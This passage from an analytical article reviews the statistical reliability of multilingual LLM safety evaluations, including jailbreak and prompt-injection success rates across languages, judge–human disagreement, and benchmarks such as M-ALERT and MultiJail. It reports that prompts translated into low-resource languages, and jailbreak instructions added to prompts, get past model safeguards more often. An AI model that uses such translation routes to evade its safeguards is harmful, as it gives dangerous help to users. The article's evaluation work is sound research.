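In Japanese, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. This 37-point gap has an interval of about 29 to 45 points. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. Before correction for multiple comparisons, this 10-point gap is significant however much the successful prompts in the two languages overlap, with a p-value of at most about 0.04. At most seven languages other than English had injection prompts, so there are up to 14 comparisons across the two models. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 14 comparisons, the 10-point gap would need fewer than about 70 discordant prompts,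 meaning prompts that succeeded in only one of the two languages. The Korean results average about 64 discordant prompts per model, so the Japanese gap could pass or fail the correction.

#### Disagreement between the judge and people

An automated judge's labels disagreed with those of human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreement rates match or exceed most of the gaps from English. Disagreement shifts a measured rate only if the judge errs more often in one direction, as it did in Japanese. On 400 prompts, annotators found 81 of one model's responses unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of these and no acceptable responses, so its labels alone would have put the model's acceptability rate at about 90% instead of 80%. For the other model, it flagged 11 of the 30 responses that annotators found unacceptable.

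Vij and colleagues used the human labels, so these errors don't directly affect the reported gaps. The errors may still have influenced those labels, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while labeling.

#### Cantonese and Farsi

The Cantonese team reports "no significant disparity" with English. Responses acceptable only in English were about as common as responses acceptable only in Cantonese, but the team doesn't give the counts. The Cantonese set had 148 prompts, and if 10% of the response pairs were acceptable in only one language, the margin of error for one model would be about 5 points. The reported result is therefore within noise, but it doesn't show that the two languages are equally safe.

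It also leaves out prompt injection, where the other teams found their largest gaps. The models rarely answered in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to half of the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42%.

For Farsi, the team counted 21 cases out of 496 in which only the English response was acceptable, but did not count those in which only the Farsi response was. The gap would be significant only if there were nine or fewer of the latter.

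Frontier Model Forum cites the exercise's best-supported findings, which are the judge's disagreement with people and weak protection against jailbreaks outside English. It also says that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, which could be read as 6,000 prompts per language, but each language had at most 699. The Forum's advice to report results by language and harm category is sound, but following it for this exercise would mean up to 90 comparisons with English across the two models, many with only 100 prompts.

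### A leaderboard built on 50 prompts

Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual evaluations, publishes a leaderboard of how often nine models give unsafe responses. Each model receives the same 50 harmful prompts in 51 languages, which yields 50 responses in English, 750 across 15 medium-resource languages and 1,750 across 35 low-resource languages. Google's translation service translates the prompts from English and the responses back into English for an automated judge.

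Welo Data explains that its English intervals are wider because English has only 50 responses, compared with 750 and 1,750 for the other language groups. It doesn't mention clustering, which suggests that the intervals were calculated as if all 1,750 low-resource responses were independent. But those responses come from 50 prompts, each in 35 versions. For a model with an unsafe rate of 30%, independent responses would give a margin of about 2 points. Miller's figures for maths problems in ten languages imply a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same problem. With that correlation, the 1,750 responses carry as much information as about 170 independent ones, and the margin is 7 points.

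The English rate is also uncertain, which widens the margin for the gap. If the model's unsafe rate in English is 10%, the margin for that rate is about 8 points and the margin for the gap is about 11, or 15 after correction for nine models. An increase of 20 points would exceed both margins for the gap, while one of 8 points would fall within them. Pairing the responses by prompt could narrow these margins.

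The page also includes advice to treat models with overlapping intervals as tied, but models can differ even when their intervals overlap. Intervals that ignore reused prompts can also be too narrow, so two models' intervals may not overlap even when the data are too noisy to distinguish them. For low-resource rates of 30% and 35%, treating responses as independent gives intervals of about 28% to 32% and 33% to 37%. With the wider margins that account for reused prompts, the intervals overlap heavily.

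A larger sample wouldn't remove the bias in how the prompts were selected. Welo Data discloses that it picked the 50 prompts to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and that it favoured languages with large gaps. Every model on the leaderboard was less safe outside English, which is expected with prompts chosen this way. The gaps show that the weakness exists on these prompts, but they would probably be smaller on a random set.

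Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes the larger study from which the prompts came. The study tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, collecting about 210,000 responses from roughly 270 prompts per language. Some of those prompts were controversial or harmless. Unsafe rates rose by 20 to 25 points in the most affected group of models, by about 15 in the next, by 6 to 9 in a third and by less than 6 in the last. If English unsafe rates are between 10% and 30% and the correlation is the same as above, the margin of error is about 4 to 6 points. The increases of 15 points or more are too large to be noise, but those of 6 to 9 points can't be judged without each model's rates.

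The article says unsafe rates rose four- to fivefold "in some cases" when discussing the two harm categories that were safest in English. The leaderboard page gives the same multiple for low-resource languages "across the models tested". That can't be true of every model in the larger study, because the last group's unsafe rates were high in every language and rose by less than 6 points.

### M-ALERT and the limits of a large sample

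*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) presents M-ALERT, a benchmark with about 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labels the responses. Llama-3-8B scored 97.77% safe in English and 95.48% in Italian. The gap is only 2.3 points, with an interval of about 1.9 to 2.7, but it would remain significant after correction for all 40 comparisons with English among the ten models that the study examines in depth.

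At this scale, small errors in judging and translation matter more than chance. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1% more of the Italian responses than of the English ones, the gap would grow by about 1 point, more than twice the sampling margin. Human reviewers gave a subset of the translations an average quality score of 0.95 out of 1, so mistranslations could also account for a gap of 1 or 2 points in either direction.

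The overall scores match an unweighted average of the 32 category scores, so a category with about 100 prompts counts as much as propaganda, which has about 1,000. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55% on propaganda in English and 97% in German. Its overall score was 1.8 points lower in English than in German, but the difference would be 0.5 points without propaganda.

Gaps in single categories can be much larger. On tax crime, Llama-3-8B's responses were 100% safe in English and 67.7% safe in Italian. The scores imply 328 prompts in this category, which gives an interval of about 27 to 37 points for the gap. The study contains 1,280 comparisons of this kind (32 categories, four languages and ten models), and this gap would remain significant after correction for all of them. Friedrich and colleagues also read examples and found that neither translation nor the judge explained the difference.

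Their measure of consistency is less convincing. QwQ-32B's responses in all five languages received the same safety label on 89% of prompts, although the model scored about 97% or 98% safe in each language. Friedrich and colleagues argue that one might expect 100%, and treat the shortfall as inconsistency between languages. But the models sampled their words at random, so running the English prompts twice would also produce some mismatches. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 11% comes from language.

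### The threefold figure from MultiJail

The claim that prompts in low-resource languages are about three times as likely to produce unsafe answers dates from 2023. Deng and colleagues tested two models from that year, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 315 prompts in each language of MultiJail. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 4.34% in three high-resource languages and 14.92% in three low-resource ones. GPT-4's rates were 3.60% and 10.16%.

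The ratios are 3.4 and 2.8. With the same allowance for reused prompts as above, their intervals are about 2.3 to 5.2 and 1.8 to 4.5, so the difference is larger than noise would explain for these six languages. The threefold figure is less certain, because ChatGPT's result depends heavily on Bengali, where its unsafe rate was 28.25%. Without Bengali, the other two low-resource languages average 8.3%, and the ratio falls to 1.9. Three languages are too few to show what is typical of low-resource languages.

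A ratio to English would be less stable still, because ChatGPT gave only two unsafe answers in English and GPT-4 gave three. The gap between resource levels also depends on the attack. Adding an English jailbreak instruction to each prompt raised unsafe rates sharply in every language, and the rates no longer depended much on resource level. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 11.15% with machine translations and 10.19% with human ones, but this 0.96-point difference is within the margin of error, which is at least 1.6 points.

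Newer studies still find a gap between resource levels, but its size varies widely. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, repeat the threefold figure as background but report a much larger difference. They tested three small open models on 385 prompts in 18 languages. With plain translation, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of prompts in high-resource languages and over 70% in the two groups with the fewest resources. They give no intervals, but the margin of error would be only about 5 points even if each group had just one language's 385 prompts. In the lowest-resource group, the average failure rate was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B.

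These are rates of non-refusal, and the study may count many useless replies as successful attacks. Its automatic filter checks a reply's language, characters and length, but not whether the reply answers the request. In the Somali control, 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were mainly in Somali but only 6% were on topic, so such a filter would probably pass many off-topic replies.

By contrast, Anthropic's system cards for two 2026 models report differences of less than 1 point among seven languages. The threefold difference was measured on two 2023 models in a handful of languages, so later work shouldn't treat it as a constant.

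### Which gaps hold up

Most of the gaps that exceed their noise are 30 points or more, in small open models. For gaps that large, 100 prompts are enough and the choice of multiple-comparisons correction doesn't matter. The meaning of these gaps is still uncertain, since a model that can't write Somali will show a huge refusal gap whether or not it gives anyone dangerous help. Comparisons between groups of languages are also more reliable than claims about single languages. Several studies with different prompts and judges find more failures in low-resource languages, though they disagree about how many more.

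Gaps based on a small subset of prompts, or on the best or worst language in a table, tend not to hold up once noise is taken into account. The English privacy result has both weaknesses. Gaps of roughly 5 to 15 points on 100 to 250 prompts fall in between, and whether they exceed the noise often depends on the discordant counts. The three 5-point gaps in the component-translation study are of this kind, and readers can judge them only because the study reports those counts. Reporting both discordant counts for each comparison would settle several of the undecidable cases below.

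In the table, negative gaps mean English did worse. The MultiJail and Minionese rows compare high-resource with low-resource languages instead of using English as the baseline.

| Result | Prompts per language | Gap (points) | Approximate 95% interval (points) | Comparisons it was picked from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SomaliBench, refusals, four models | 100 | 40 to 93 | 31 to 50 for the smallest, 88 to 98 for the largest (published) | 4 | Outside noise |
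| SomaliBench, harmful answers, Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 10 | 3 to 16 | 4 | Outside noise |
| Ten-language exercise, privacy, Model A | Up to 148 | −8 | −16 to 0 | About 70 | Within noise |
| Ten-language exercise, privacy, Model B | Up to 148 | −14 | −24 to −4 | About 70 | Undecidable |
| French, private information | 36 | −6 to −8 | −19 to 3 for a three-prompt difference | Several subsets, 2 models | Within noise |
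| Japanese, privacy subset, one model | 48 | −2 | −9 to 5 at the narrowest | Several subsets, 2 models | Within noise |
| Korean, prompt injection, both models | 251 | 14 | 8 to 20 | Up to 7 | Outside noise |
| Japanese, prompt injection, weaker model | 251 | 37 | 29 to 45 | Up to 14 | Outside noise |
| Japanese, prompt injection, other model | 251 | 10 | 2 to 18 | Up to 14 | Undecidable |
| Cantonese, all categories tested | 148 | Not published | About ±5 | 1 | Within noise, equality not shown |
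| Farsi, all categories tested | 248 | At most 4 | Depends on an unpublished count | 1 | Undecidable |
| 50-prompt leaderboard, low-resource languages | 50 | Varies by model | About ±11 | 9 | Outside noise above about 15 points, for prompts chosen to show a gap |
| 78-language study behind the leaderboard | About 270 | Under 6 to 25 | ±4 to ±6 | 10 | Outside noise from 15 points, undecidable at 6 to 9 |
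| M-ALERT, Llama-3-8B, Italian, overall | 15,000 | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.7 | 40 | Outside noise, but judge or translation error could explain it |
| M-ALERT, Llama-3-8B, Italian, tax crime | 328 | 32 | 27 to 37 | 1,280 | Outside noise |
| MultiJail, ChatGPT | 315 | 11 | 7 to 14 | 2 | Outside noise for the six languages tested |
| Minionese, Llama-3.1-8B, plain translation | 385 | Over 62 | About ±5 | 3 | Outside noise for refusals, unclear for harm |
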